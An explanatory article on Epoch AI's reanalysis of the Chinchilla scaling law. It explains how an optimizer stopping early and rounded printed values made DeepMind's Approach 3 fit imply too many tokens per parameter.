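# Epoch AI's replication of the Chinchilla scaling law and its critique of Approach 3

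## The 2022 Chinchilla paper and its three methods

The Chinchilla scaling law is an empirical rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, estimated the rule in three ways, known as Approaches 1, 2 and 3. The rule is named after Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test it. Approaches 1 and 2 led to the familiar figure of about 20 tokens of text per model parameter, while Approach 3 implied smaller models and more text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil et al., 2024), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, later found that DeepMind had fitted Approach 3 incorrectly.

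A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. The loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, roughly 6 × N × D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a fuller count for six models and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

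If C is fixed, the product of N and D is too, so doubling the parameters halves the text. A model that is too large for its budget is trained on too little text, and one that is too small cannot make full use of its training text. The compute-optimal choice is the N and D between these extremes that give the lowest loss for that C. Finding it mattered in practice because developers usually know their budget in advance and can afford to train a very large model only once.

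Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute (C) to train a larger model, with parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and training tokens (D) only as C^0.27. A tenfold increase in compute would call for a model more than five times as large but less than twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

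### Approaches 1 and 2

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They matched the learning rate schedule to the length of each run, which matters for all three methods. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and normally falls over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model, so when they read off a loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high and the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made training on less data look less effective than it is, and that it contributed to the advice to grow models faster than data.

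Approach 1 fixes the model size and varies the number of tokens. For each size, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, the team trained four models with schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16. They smoothed and interpolated each training curve to get the loss at every amount of compute in the run. For each of 1,500 logarithmically spaced values of compute C, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its parameter count N and token count D. Power laws fitted to these runs showed N and D each growing as C^0.50.

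Approach 2 fixes the compute instead. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, setting D so that every run used the exact budget. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the final losses as a function of N and took its lowest point as the best size. A power law through the nine lowest points gave exponents of 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D. Repeating this on two other datasets, a web scrape called C4 and a collection of GitHub code, gave 0.50 and 0.53 for N.

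### Approach 3 and the loss formula

Approaches 1 and 2 both look for the best run at each budget. Approach 3 takes the final losses of all the runs, good and bad, and fits one formula to them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. They chose this form because it follows a standard statistical decomposition of prediction error. Based on theory, they loosely expected the exponents to be near one half.

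The fit has five unknowns: E, A, B, α and β. For each run, the team applied the Huber loss to the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but linearly with large ones. The threshold between small and large errors, δ, was 0.001, or an error of about 0.1 per cent. The team reports that a larger δ made the formula fit the low-compute runs too closely and predict held-out larger runs poorly, while a smaller δ made no difference.

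The paper gives the objective as the sum of these Huber losses over all runs. The team minimized it with L-BFGS, an algorithm that lowers the loss step by step from a starting point until it stops making progress. Because L-BFGS can stop at a local minimum, they ran it from all 4,500 points on a grid (five values each for α, β and log E, and six each for log A and log B) and kept the best result. The paper reports E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

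The compute-optimal allocation follows from the formula by calculus. Hoffmann and colleagues print only the result; *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) writes out the steps for a formula of the same form. Since C = 6ND, D equals C/(6N), and substituting this leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (C/6)^(−β) × N^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The minimum lies where the two rates of change cancel:

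αA × N^(−α−1) = βB × (C/6)^(−β) × N^(β−1)

Multiplying both sides by N^(α+1) and rearranging gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

and taking the root gives the allocation:

N_opt = G(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^(1−a)

where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

E has dropped out because it does not depend on N or D. The allocation exponent a depends only on α and β. If they are equal, a is one half and the optimal ratio D/N is the same at every scale. If β is smaller than α, the data penalty shrinks more slowly than the parameter penalty, so the optimal number of tokens grows faster than the number of parameters, and D/N rises as C^(1−2a). With the a of 0.46 that Hoffmann and colleagues report for Approach 3, each tenfold increase in compute raises the optimal tokens per parameter by about a fifth.

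### The gap at Gopher's budget

The three exponents look close, and Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted all three as evidence that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. They bootstrapped an interval for each exponent by repeating the estimate on 100 random samples of 80 per cent of the data and reporting the 10th and 90th percentiles. The table shows the exponents and their intervals alongside the model size that each method gives for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Its last three columns show tokens per parameter for compute-optimal models of three sizes, calculated by dividing the paper's projected token counts by N.

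| Method | Exponent a | Interval for a | Best N at Gopher's budget | D/N at 1 billion parameters | D/N at 67 billion | D/N at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 67 billion | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Approach 2 | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 63 billion | 20 | 25 | 27 |
| Approach 3 | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 40 billion | 27 | 61 | 94 |

A small difference in the exponent a matters because the fit is extrapolated to Gopher's budget, which is almost 200 times the largest budget in Approach 2. At Gopher's budget, a model with 40 billion parameters would be trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's fit implies a ratio of about 70. The interval for Approach 3 is also odd because it is only 0.001 wide, compared with 0.072 for Approach 2, and the rounded estimate of 0.46 falls just outside it.

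Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that Approach 3 favoured smaller models. They explained that runs of up to 10^21 FLOP lay further from the fitted formula than larger runs did. Because the Huber loss limits the influence of large errors, the fit in effect treated the smaller runs as outliers and gave more weight to the larger ones. On logarithmic axes, the optimal model size N rises slightly more slowly at higher compute, so a fit weighted toward the larger runs projects a smaller model. In an appendix, they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points on the compute-optimal frontier and got different projections, which they took as a sign that even smaller models might be best at large compute budgets.

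On this account, the 40 billion figure was not a mistake and might even have been the better estimate. That explanation was reasonable to believe in 2022, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's own projections, where the methods already disagree at 1 billion parameters, well inside the range of the experiments.

Chinchilla's size followed Approaches 1 and 2. Hoffmann and colleagues described the best size for Gopher's compute budget as between 40 and 70 billion parameters and chose the larger end, citing "dataset and computational efficiency considerations". Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Data was probably a constraint, since even at 1.4 trillion tokens, training went through the most heavily sampled source, a web collection, 1.24 times. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation, scoring 67.6 per cent against 60.0 on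 MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. That result is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but it doesn't show whether 70 billion parameters was better than 40 billion, because DeepMind trained no 40-billion-parameter model.

### Work that relied on the printed values

Approach 3 is the only one of the three methods that predicts the loss for any parameter count N and number of training tokens D. Otherwise, its disagreement with the other two might have mattered little. Approaches 1 and 2 only give the best model for a given compute budget. Approach 3's formula also separates the penalty for too few parameters from the penalty for too little text. With the printed values, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla. By these values, most of Gopher's penalty came from too little text.

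Developers often have good reason to train a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal. Running a smaller model takes less compute, so if a model will serve many users, the savings in use can outweigh the extra training. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) fixed a target loss and looked for the parameter count N and number of training tokens D that reach it with the least total compute, counting 6N operations per training token and 2N per token processed in use. This has no closed-form solution, so they solved it numerically, using the coefficients from the Chinchilla paper. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model with an expected 10^13 tokens of use, they found that a model with 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training data would need 28 per cent less total compute. They also trained 47 models, at up to 10,000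 tokens per parameter, and found that loss kept falling even at these extreme ratios.

Besiroglu and colleagues list others who used DeepMind's fitted values. Faiz and colleagues used them to weigh the carbon footprint of training against the loss it achieves. Corrêa and colleagues used them to choose the size and training time of a small open model, TeenyTinyLlama. The blogger nostalgebraist used them in the widely read post "chinchilla's wild implications" to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of text to train larger models on.

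Epoch AI's researchers had also used these values to put an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could stand in for human researchers. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, by Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023), used them to analyse how far extra training can reduce the compute needed to run a model, and David Owen cited them in an attempt to predict benchmark scores from model and data size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared the Chinchilla loss function with the Kaplan one to estimate how much compute the change of scaling rule had saved. The estimated saving was a factor of 1.75 for models at the scale of GPT-2, rising to 4 at the scale of Google's PaLM.

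## The April 2024 replication: data read from a figure and a new fit

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You of Epoch AI set out to repeat DeepMind's Approach 3 fit. They say they asked DeepMind for its data and got no response until after they had published. They worked instead from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and released their results on 17 April 2024.

Epoch AI trained no new models, and one reader objected online to the paper's subtitle, "A replication attempt". The reader said it seemed to announce that the whole Chinchilla result had failed to replicate, and that "reanalyzed" would have been fairer. One of the Epoch authors answered that one of the three approaches does fail to replicate, because of a software bug in DeepMind's optimizer. "Reanalysis" does describe the work better, since the paper tests whether DeepMind's stated procedure, applied to DeepMind's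 own data, leads to the values DeepMind printed. Without new training runs, it can't show whether DeepMind's runs would come out the same way twice.

### Reading the data from the figure

The figure is a scatter plot of training runs, with training compute C on the horizontal axis, model size N on the vertical axis, and loss L shown by colour. The number of training tokens D follows from C = 6ND.

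DeepMind had saved the plot as vector graphics, so the file holds the coordinates and fill colour of every point. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the paper's PDF to SVG, a text format for vector images, and wrote a script to read each point. They used the positions of the labels and lines on the axes to turn coordinates into compute and model size.

Loss was harder to recover because the colour bar beside the plot has only 256 colours, covering 2.00 to 5.00 on a logarithmic scale. Neighbouring colours therefore differ by about 0.36 per cent in loss, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the precision at roughly 0.01. That is coarse for this fit, in which the Huber loss has a threshold of only 0.1 per cent for large errors. But rounding to the nearest colour should raise losses about as often as it lowers them, so it adds noise without biasing the fit.

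A mistake on the model-size axis could do more harm. The axis has no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the middle of each text label lined up with its value. If a label was misplaced, the model sizes near it would all be wrong in the same direction. The script derived token counts from model size, so they would be wrong in the opposite direction, and the error in tokens per parameter would be about twice the error in model size.

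The script recovered 245 of DeepMind's 400 or more runs. Five of them, all at around 10^19 FLOP, had losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of other models with similar compute. Each had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. At that budget, 0.4 tokens per parameter means a model with about 2 billion parameters trained on only 800 million tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the high losses and excluded the five runs from their main fit, which therefore used 240 runs.

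### The new fit

Besiroglu and colleagues kept DeepMind's loss formula, Huber threshold and grid of starting points, and ran the minimization until it converged. The table compares their values with DeepMind's. The DeepMind column uses the more precise values that Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source file.

| | Epoch fit | Standard error | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
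| E | 1.8172 | 0.03 | 1.6934 |
| A | 482.01 | 124.58 | 406.4 |
| B | 2085.43 | 1293.23 | 410.7 |
| α | 0.3478 | 0.02 | 0.3392 |
| β | 0.3658 | 0.02 | 0.2849 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.513 | 0.018 | 0.457 |
| Runs | 240 | | over 400 |

DeepMind's a is calculated here from its two exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues print 0.454, which is the lower end of DeepMind's interval.

The Epoch fit is easy to reproduce. Besiroglu and colleagues released their notebook, the reconstructed data and the extraction code. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a separate fit to the same 240 runs with nearly identical results: E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672.

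B differs most in the table, with Epoch's value five times DeepMind's. This difference means little on its own, because a larger B raises the data penalty B/D^β but a larger β lowers it. E can absorb some of the difference too. At 10 billion training tokens, E and the data penalty add up to almost the same total, 2.276 with Epoch's values and 2.275 with DeepMind's, but at a trillion tokens the totals are 1.90 and 1.85. With DeepMind's values, extra text can remove more of the loss, which favours smaller models trained on more tokens.

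To judge whether gaps like these could be due to chance, Besiroglu and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much the fitted values would vary from one set of runs to another. They drew 240 runs at random from the original 240, with replacement, so some runs appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted the formula to this resample and repeated the process 4,000 times. The spread of the results gives the standard errors in the table. For these refits they used a related minimizer, BFGS, which they found came very close to the minimum without a grid of starting points.

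The bootstrap also shows which parameters rise and fall together, and a chi-squared test takes this into account. For a single parameter, the test statistic would be the gap between the two estimates, measured in standard errors and squared. For all five together it is

(μ − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − ν)

where μ holds DeepMind's values, ν holds Epoch's, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the parameters vary singly and in pairs across the resamples. Besiroglu and colleagues used logarithms for A, B and E. If DeepMind's values were the best fit to the full data and the 240 runs were a random part of it, the statistic should come out at around 5. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large under those assumptions, was below 10^−48, which corresponds to a statistic of more than 230. When the team let the five odd runs into the resampling, which makes the estimates more variable,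 it was still below 10^−35.

Tested individually, E (p = 2.6 × 10^−6) and β (p = 1.1 × 10^−4) differ significantly between the two fits, while A, B and α do not. The fits therefore roughly agree on how loss falls as models grow, but disagree on how quickly the benefit of more text diminishes and on how much loss would remain with unlimited model size and data.

The test assumes that the 240 runs are a random sample of DeepMind's data, which is hard to check from outside. They may not be, since Besiroglu and colleagues took the points visible in the figure and then removed five. An unrepresentative sample could shift the estimates somewhat, but it would be a poor explanation for DeepMind's very narrow interval, which was a separate part of Epoch's case.

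### Three charges against the original fit

Besiroglu and colleagues first argued that DeepMind's formula fits DeepMind's own data poorly. Epoch's fit had a smaller error than the fit published in the Chinchilla paper on 90 per cent of the runs, and 98 per cent of Epoch's Huber losses were below the median loss of DeepMind's fit. DeepMind's errors were also visibly not centred on zero, while Epoch's clustered tightly around it.

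They backed this up with a likelihood ratio test. They defined a probability distribution in which observations with a smaller Huber loss are more probable, then compared the probability of the whole dataset under each set of values. They report a p-value below 10^−235. The log-likelihoods in the revised paper, 562 for DeepMind's printed values and 880 for Epoch's, give a p-value nearer 10^−134, which is just as decisive. Much of the difference in fit came from rounding in DeepMind's printed values, but the more precise values still fit significantly worse than Epoch's.

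The second charge concerned the interval for the allocation exponent a, which DeepMind gave as 0.454 to 0.455. Epoch's standard error for a is 0.018. An 80 per cent interval extends 1.28 standard errors either side of the estimate, so Epoch's is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018, or about 0.046, wide. DeepMind's is 0.001 wide, 46 times narrower. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval that narrow would take 46² = 2,116 times as many runs, or about 508,000 instead of 240.

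The paper gives the number as 600,000. It rounds the factor of 46 up to 50 and gives the square as 2,500, but then prints the product as 240 × 2,116 = 600,000, using the square of the unrounded 46. The correct multiplication for 600,000 is 240 × 2,500. The requirement is therefore 500,000 to 600,000 runs, whereas DeepMind probably had between 400 and 500.

The argument leaves a wide margin for error. DeepMind rounded the ends of its interval to three decimals, so the true width could have been almost 0.002. It also resampled differently, refitting to random samples of 80 per cent of the data. If no run appeared twice in a sample, that method would give an interval about half as wide as Epoch's. Even allowing for both, DeepMind would have needed about 30,000 runs. Losses recorded partway through training could have supplied more observations, but, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, DeepMind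 reported using only each model's final loss. Reaching 500,000 observations would also have taken more than a thousand readings per run, and neighbouring readings from one training curve carry nearly the same information. The procedure was faulty, and DeepMind later traced the fault to an optimizer that stopped too early.

The third criticism was that Approach 3 contradicted the rest of the Chinchilla paper, because it implied about 70 tokens per parameter while the rest implied about 20. With the Epoch fit, there is no need for Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation of the gap. At Chinchilla's training compute of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, the fit gives an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. Epoch's interval for a also overlaps those from Approaches 1 and 2.

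Of the three, this is the most persuasive to a reader who doubts the reconstruction, because the conflict is between DeepMind's own results. The conflict alone doesn't show which approach was wrong. The new fit shows that the error was in DeepMind's fit for Approach 3, since the same formula, fitted to largely the same runs, gives an answer in line with Approaches 1 and 2 once the minimization runs to the end.

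Agreement at Chinchilla's scale still leaves the best ratio of tokens to parameters uncertain for much larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP or more, with a central estimate of about 16. At exactly 10^26 FLOP, a ratio of 4 would mean training a model with about 2 trillion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, and a ratio of 40 would mean training one with about 650 billion parameters on 26 trillion tokens. They argue that narrowing this range before training at that scale would be expected to save a meaningful fraction of the compute.

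### Derek Jones's check of the model sizes

In the blog post *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, Derek Jones (2024) extracted the points again, this time from the drawing commands in the PDF. Jones's compute values matched Epoch's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10 per cent. The model-size axis had no tick marks, so Epoch's code estimated the height of the text labels to find their centres. Jones concluded that this estimate was off and had caused the difference.

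Jones had used different reference points, taking the top edge of the plot as 100 billion parameters and the dashed horizontal line beside the 40 billion label as exactly 40 billion. Besiroglu replied, with some uncertainty, that the line was at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, judging by the published values for Gopher's compute budget. Jones then checked a neighbouring plot that also shows model size, found that the line was at 39.554 billion, and wrote that the difference from 40 billion was enough to explain the 10 per cent.

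A gap of about 1 per cent at the line can grow to 10 per cent at the smallest models because the axis is logarithmic. Both scales start from 100 billion at the top, and a slight error in the spacing grows with distance from that point. The line is only 0.4 orders of magnitude below it, while the smallest models are more than three.

Jones's post nevertheless gives "corrected" label positions and a new fit, which appear to rest on the older assumption. The corrected positions put the dashed line at exactly 40 billion. Epoch's original positions for the 100 billion, 10 billion, 1 billion and 100 million labels put it at 39.554 billion, the figure Jones reached after Besiroglu's reply. Epoch's code also listed the line as 40 billion, a small inconsistency, but its other labels seem to have been spaced correctly.

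The refit still shows how much an error of this size would matter. With the altered model sizes, Jones's bootstrap gave E = 1.80, A = 370, B = 2,399, α = 0.33 and β = 0.37, each within one standard error of Epoch's value. Larger errors also seem tolerable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later reran Epoch's code with three versions of the model sizes that differed by up to 15 per cent, and the optimal ratio stayed near 20.

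### The five excluded runs

The fit is much more sensitive to the five runs that Epoch left out. In an appendix, Besiroglu and colleagues put them back and report that their main conclusions hold, with a new optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter. For all 245 runs, they report E = 1.89, A = 463.3, B = 12,530, α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, with an allocation exponent a of 0.512.

These numbers don't fit together. Since a is β/(α + β), the printed exponents give 0.452/0.797 = 0.567, not 0.512. The optimal ratio follows from the allocation formulas in the previous section:

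D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

With the printed values and Chinchilla's compute, the first factor is about 7,730 and the second about 0.00082, so the optimum is roughly 6 tokens per parameter. This corresponds to a model with 124 billion parameters trained on 790 billion tokens. Rounding in the exponents could change the ratio by only a few per cent. The same values give 25.6 tokens per parameter at a budget of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is some 30,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

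This arithmetic from the published table can't show which printed number is wrong. The 0.512 is suspiciously close to the main fit's 0.5126 and may have been copied from it. If 0.512 and α are both correct, β would have to be about 0.362, almost the same as in the fit without the outliers.

A rise in β is to be expected, however, because the five runs combine very little text with very high losses, and the formula can match them only if the data penalty rises steeply as D gets small. A steep curve also flattens sooner as D grows, so under this fit more text lowers the loss little at large budgets, and the optimal models are bigger. The estimate of 6 is imprecise, because the standard error of β more than doubles, to 0.054, and that of B is 61,650, almost five times B.

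E and β still differ significantly from DeepMind's values when the five runs are included, with p-values of 2.0 × 10^−5 and 2.4 × 10^−3, so the case against those values holds either way. The agreement with 20 tokens per parameter is less secure than the appendix suggests, because on the printed values it depends on leaving out five of the 245 runs.

There are good reasons to leave out the five runs, though later papers disagree on them. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also drops the five and attributes their high losses to poor optimization. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) excludes the ten runs with the least training data, on the grounds that models so early in training have not yet settled into a power law. Poor optimization would make the runs bad data, but under the second explanation they may be good data from a region where the loss formula doesn't apply, which would make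 the formula less general than it looks. The distinction matters little for choosing the size of a large model, because someone planning to train at around 20 tokens per parameter doesn't need a formula that also works at 0.4.

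## The DeepMind authors' reply and the May 2024 revision

Within a month of Epoch AI's release, DeepMind's Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, explained on Twitter that the team's fitting code had averaged the Huber loss over the training runs, although the paper describes a sum. As a result, the minimization routine, L-BFGS-B, stopped before reaching the minimum in both the main fit and the bootstrap refits. Besiroglu and colleagues give this account in the revised version of their paper, dated 16 May 2024. They add that the Chinchilla paper reports its fitted values with too few digits, a second cause that their April version had missed.

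In an online discussion, one of the Epoch authors wrote that making the same mistake on the reconstructed data reproduces DeepMind's values, and took this as a sign that the reconstruction was good enough. The revised paper doesn't report that refit. If the match is as close as the author described, it is strong evidence for Borgeaud's explanation but weaker evidence for the reconstruction, because a search's result depends less on the data when the search stops early.

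### How averaging stopped the search

Dividing a sum by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so in theory averaging and summing give the same five parameters. They differ in practice because the software has to decide when to stop. The documentation for SciPy's *minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')*, a widely used Python version of L-BFGS-B, gives the stopping rule. The search ends once

(f_k − f_(k+1)) / max(|f_k|, |f_(k+1)|, 1) ≤ ftol

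where f_k is the quantity being minimized after k steps and ftol is a tolerance, set by default to about 2.2 × 10^−9.

When f is large, this rule measures relative progress. When f is below 1, the denominator is 1, so the rule compares the raw improvement with the tolerance. DeepMind's f was far below 1. With the Huber threshold δ at 0.001, a run for which the formula is off by 0.01, or about 1 per cent, has a Huber loss of 0.001 × (0.01 − 0.0005), or roughly 10^−5. If the formula is typically off by that much, the average loss is about 10^−5 and the sum over 240 runs is about 0.0023.

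If the next step would improve the fit by 0.01 per cent, the average would fall by about 10^−9, less than half the tolerance, so the search would end. The sum would fall by about 2.3 × 10^−7, a hundred times the tolerance, so the search would continue. At this level of error, the averaged version stops once a step improves the fit by less than about 0.02 per cent, while the summed version continues until the improvement is below 0.0001 per cent.

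Averaging weakens SciPy's second stopping rule in the same way. This rule ends the search when no component of the gradient, the slope in each parameter's direction, is larger than 10^−5 in absolute value. Beyond the threshold δ, the Huber loss has a slope of exactly ±0.001. The averaged slope with respect to log E therefore can't exceed 0.001, even if the fit errs in the same direction on every run. That slope meets the rule once the positive and negative contributions cancel to within 1 per cent of this maximum. If the loss were summed over the 240 runs, they would have to cancel to within 0.004 per cent of the sum's maximum.

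With this formula, a search that gains only 0.02 per cent per step can still have many steps left. B and β can offset each other, so the fitting error forms a long valley with an almost level floor. A search gets down the sides quickly, then follows the floor in many steps that each gain very little. DeepMind's search probably stopped somewhere along the floor. The grid of 4,500 starting points gave little protection, because the same rules ended every search and the team could only choose the best of the results.

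Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the early stop to a "high loss scale", which is confusing because averaging makes the loss smaller. The tolerance was too high relative to the loss. DeepMind could have avoided the problem by summing the losses, as its paper describes, or by dividing both tolerances by the number of runs.

The same combination is still in use. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of how researchers fit scaling laws, points out that L-BFGS and the related BFGS stop when the solution barely changes between steps, and finds that the choice of optimizer, among many other decisions, affects the fitted law. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, define the fitting error as an average and minimize it with SciPy's default settings, which they describe as common practice. They also developed a slower algorithm that puts a guaranteed lower bound on the fitting error, which let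 them measure how far above the minimum the usual method ends. On four sets of training runs, one of them Epoch's reconstructed data, searches from 3,125 starting points ended with errors 2 to 180 per cent above it. They varied the number of starting points but not the tolerance, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the excess error comes from averaging.

### Why the intervals were so narrow

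Each bootstrap resample has its minimum at a slightly different place along the valley, but an optimizer that stops early may miss these differences. DeepMind's refits ended in nearly the same place whichever runs were in the sample, so the interval for the allocation exponent a was only 0.001 wide. That width reflected where the optimizer stopped and had little to do with how precisely the data determine a.

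Besiroglu and colleagues write that the parameters moved little from their initial values during bootstrapping. That can't be literally true if the refits began from the grid in the Chinchilla paper. That grid's values of α and β are multiples of 0.5, so the nearest starting values of a are 0.43 and 0.5, well outside DeepMind's interval of 0.454 to 0.455. The refits must have moved some distance before stopping close together.

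The refits also stopped at a different point from the main fit. DeepMind's unrounded exponents give an a of 0.4565, just above the top of the interval. Refits to random parts of a dataset should scatter around the fit to the whole dataset, so this alone was a sign that something had gone wrong.

### The rounding error

The Chinchilla paper prints β as 0.28, while the comments in its source file give 0.2849. This small difference matters because β is the power to which the number of training tokens, D, is raised. At 10^11 tokens, D^0.0049 is about 1.13, so using the printed value raises the data penalty B/D^β by 13 per cent, from 0.302 to 0.342. Changing B from 410.7 to about 465 would have the same effect, so it makes little sense to print B to four digits and β to two.

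The inflation grows with D and reaches 15 per cent at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. It always raises the predicted loss, which explains why the prediction errors from DeepMind's fit were not centred on zero in Epoch's April comparison. Rounding α from 0.3392 to 0.34 has the opposite effect, but lowers the parameter penalty by only about 2 per cent at 10 billion parameters.

To separate the effects of rounding and early stopping, Besiroglu and colleagues compared the log-likelihoods of DeepMind's rounded and unrounded values with that of their own fit. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit.

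| | DeepMind, rounded | DeepMind, unrounded | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, 240 runs | 562 | 838 | 880 |
| Log-likelihood, all 245 runs | 532 | 714 | 758 |
| Average miss, 240 runs | 1.8% | 0.56% | 0.47% |

The last row is a calculation from the first. With such a small δ and a scale that is free to vary, the probability distribution they used is practically a two-sided exponential. Its log-likelihood is

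−n × (ln(2m) + 1)

where n is the number of runs and m is the average absolute gap between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. Solving for m gives the average miss.

On the 240 runs, restoring the missing digits closes 276 of the 318 points (87 per cent) between DeepMind's printed values and Epoch's, so rounding caused most of the visible misfit. Early stopping accounts for the other 42 points. They are hard to see on a plot because they raise the average error only from 0.47 to 0.56 per cent, but the likelihood ratio test gives a p-value of about 10^−16. Including the five outliers barely changes this result.

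Going from the unrounded fit to Epoch's lowers the average Huber loss by only about 10^−6. This is only a few hundred times the tolerance for a single step, so an optimizer taking many small steps along the valley could easily stop before achieving any of that improvement.

Besiroglu and colleagues warn that early stopping is not a minor problem, even though the plots look similar once the rounding is corrected. They are right, as the recommended model sizes show. But in their closing discussion they still attribute all the problems to the optimizer, which contradicts their finding that most of the poor fit came from rounding.

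### The effect at Chinchilla's budget

The allocation formulas give the best model size for each set of parameters at Chinchilla's training compute of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. For the Epoch fit, αA/βB is 167.6/762.9, or 0.220. Raising this to the power 1/(α + β) = 1/0.7136 gives G = 0.120. Since C/6 is 9.8 × 10^22, the best size is

N_opt = 0.120 × (9.8 × 10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 7.3 × 10^10

or 73 billion parameters. Dividing C/6 by this gives 1.34 trillion tokens. The table repeats the calculation for DeepMind's values. Its last three rows give the predicted penalties for the actual Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

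| | DeepMind, rounded | DeepMind, unrounded | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation exponent a | 0.4516 | 0.4565 | 0.5126 |
| Best N | 32 billion | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Best D | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.34 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |
| Chinchilla's parameter penalty | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla's data penalty | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's loss above E | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |

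At Gopher's slightly smaller budget, the unrounded values give 40 billion parameters, the size Hoffmann and colleagues report for Approach 3, so they must have calculated it before rounding. The rounded values printed in the paper give about 32 billion parameters, even further from the result of the other two approaches.

Besiroglu and colleagues describe DeepMind's fit as implying "approximately 70" tokens per parameter. This figure is best treated as rough, because at Chinchilla's compute budget the unrounded values give 59 and the rounded values give 93. Under DeepMind's fit, the optimal ratio rises with compute, and the unrounded values give 70 only at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times Chinchilla's budget.

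Although 59 and 18 tokens per parameter are far apart, choosing the wrong ratio raises the loss only slightly. By the Epoch fit, a model with 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens would have a loss only 0.003 above the best possible at that budget. But loss falls slowly with scale. Along the optimal path, the loss above E shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.178) for the Epoch fit, so making up the 0.003 would take about 13 per cent more compute. Making up the gap for the 32-billion-parameter model would take about 26 per cent more, and either increase would be expensive in a large training run.

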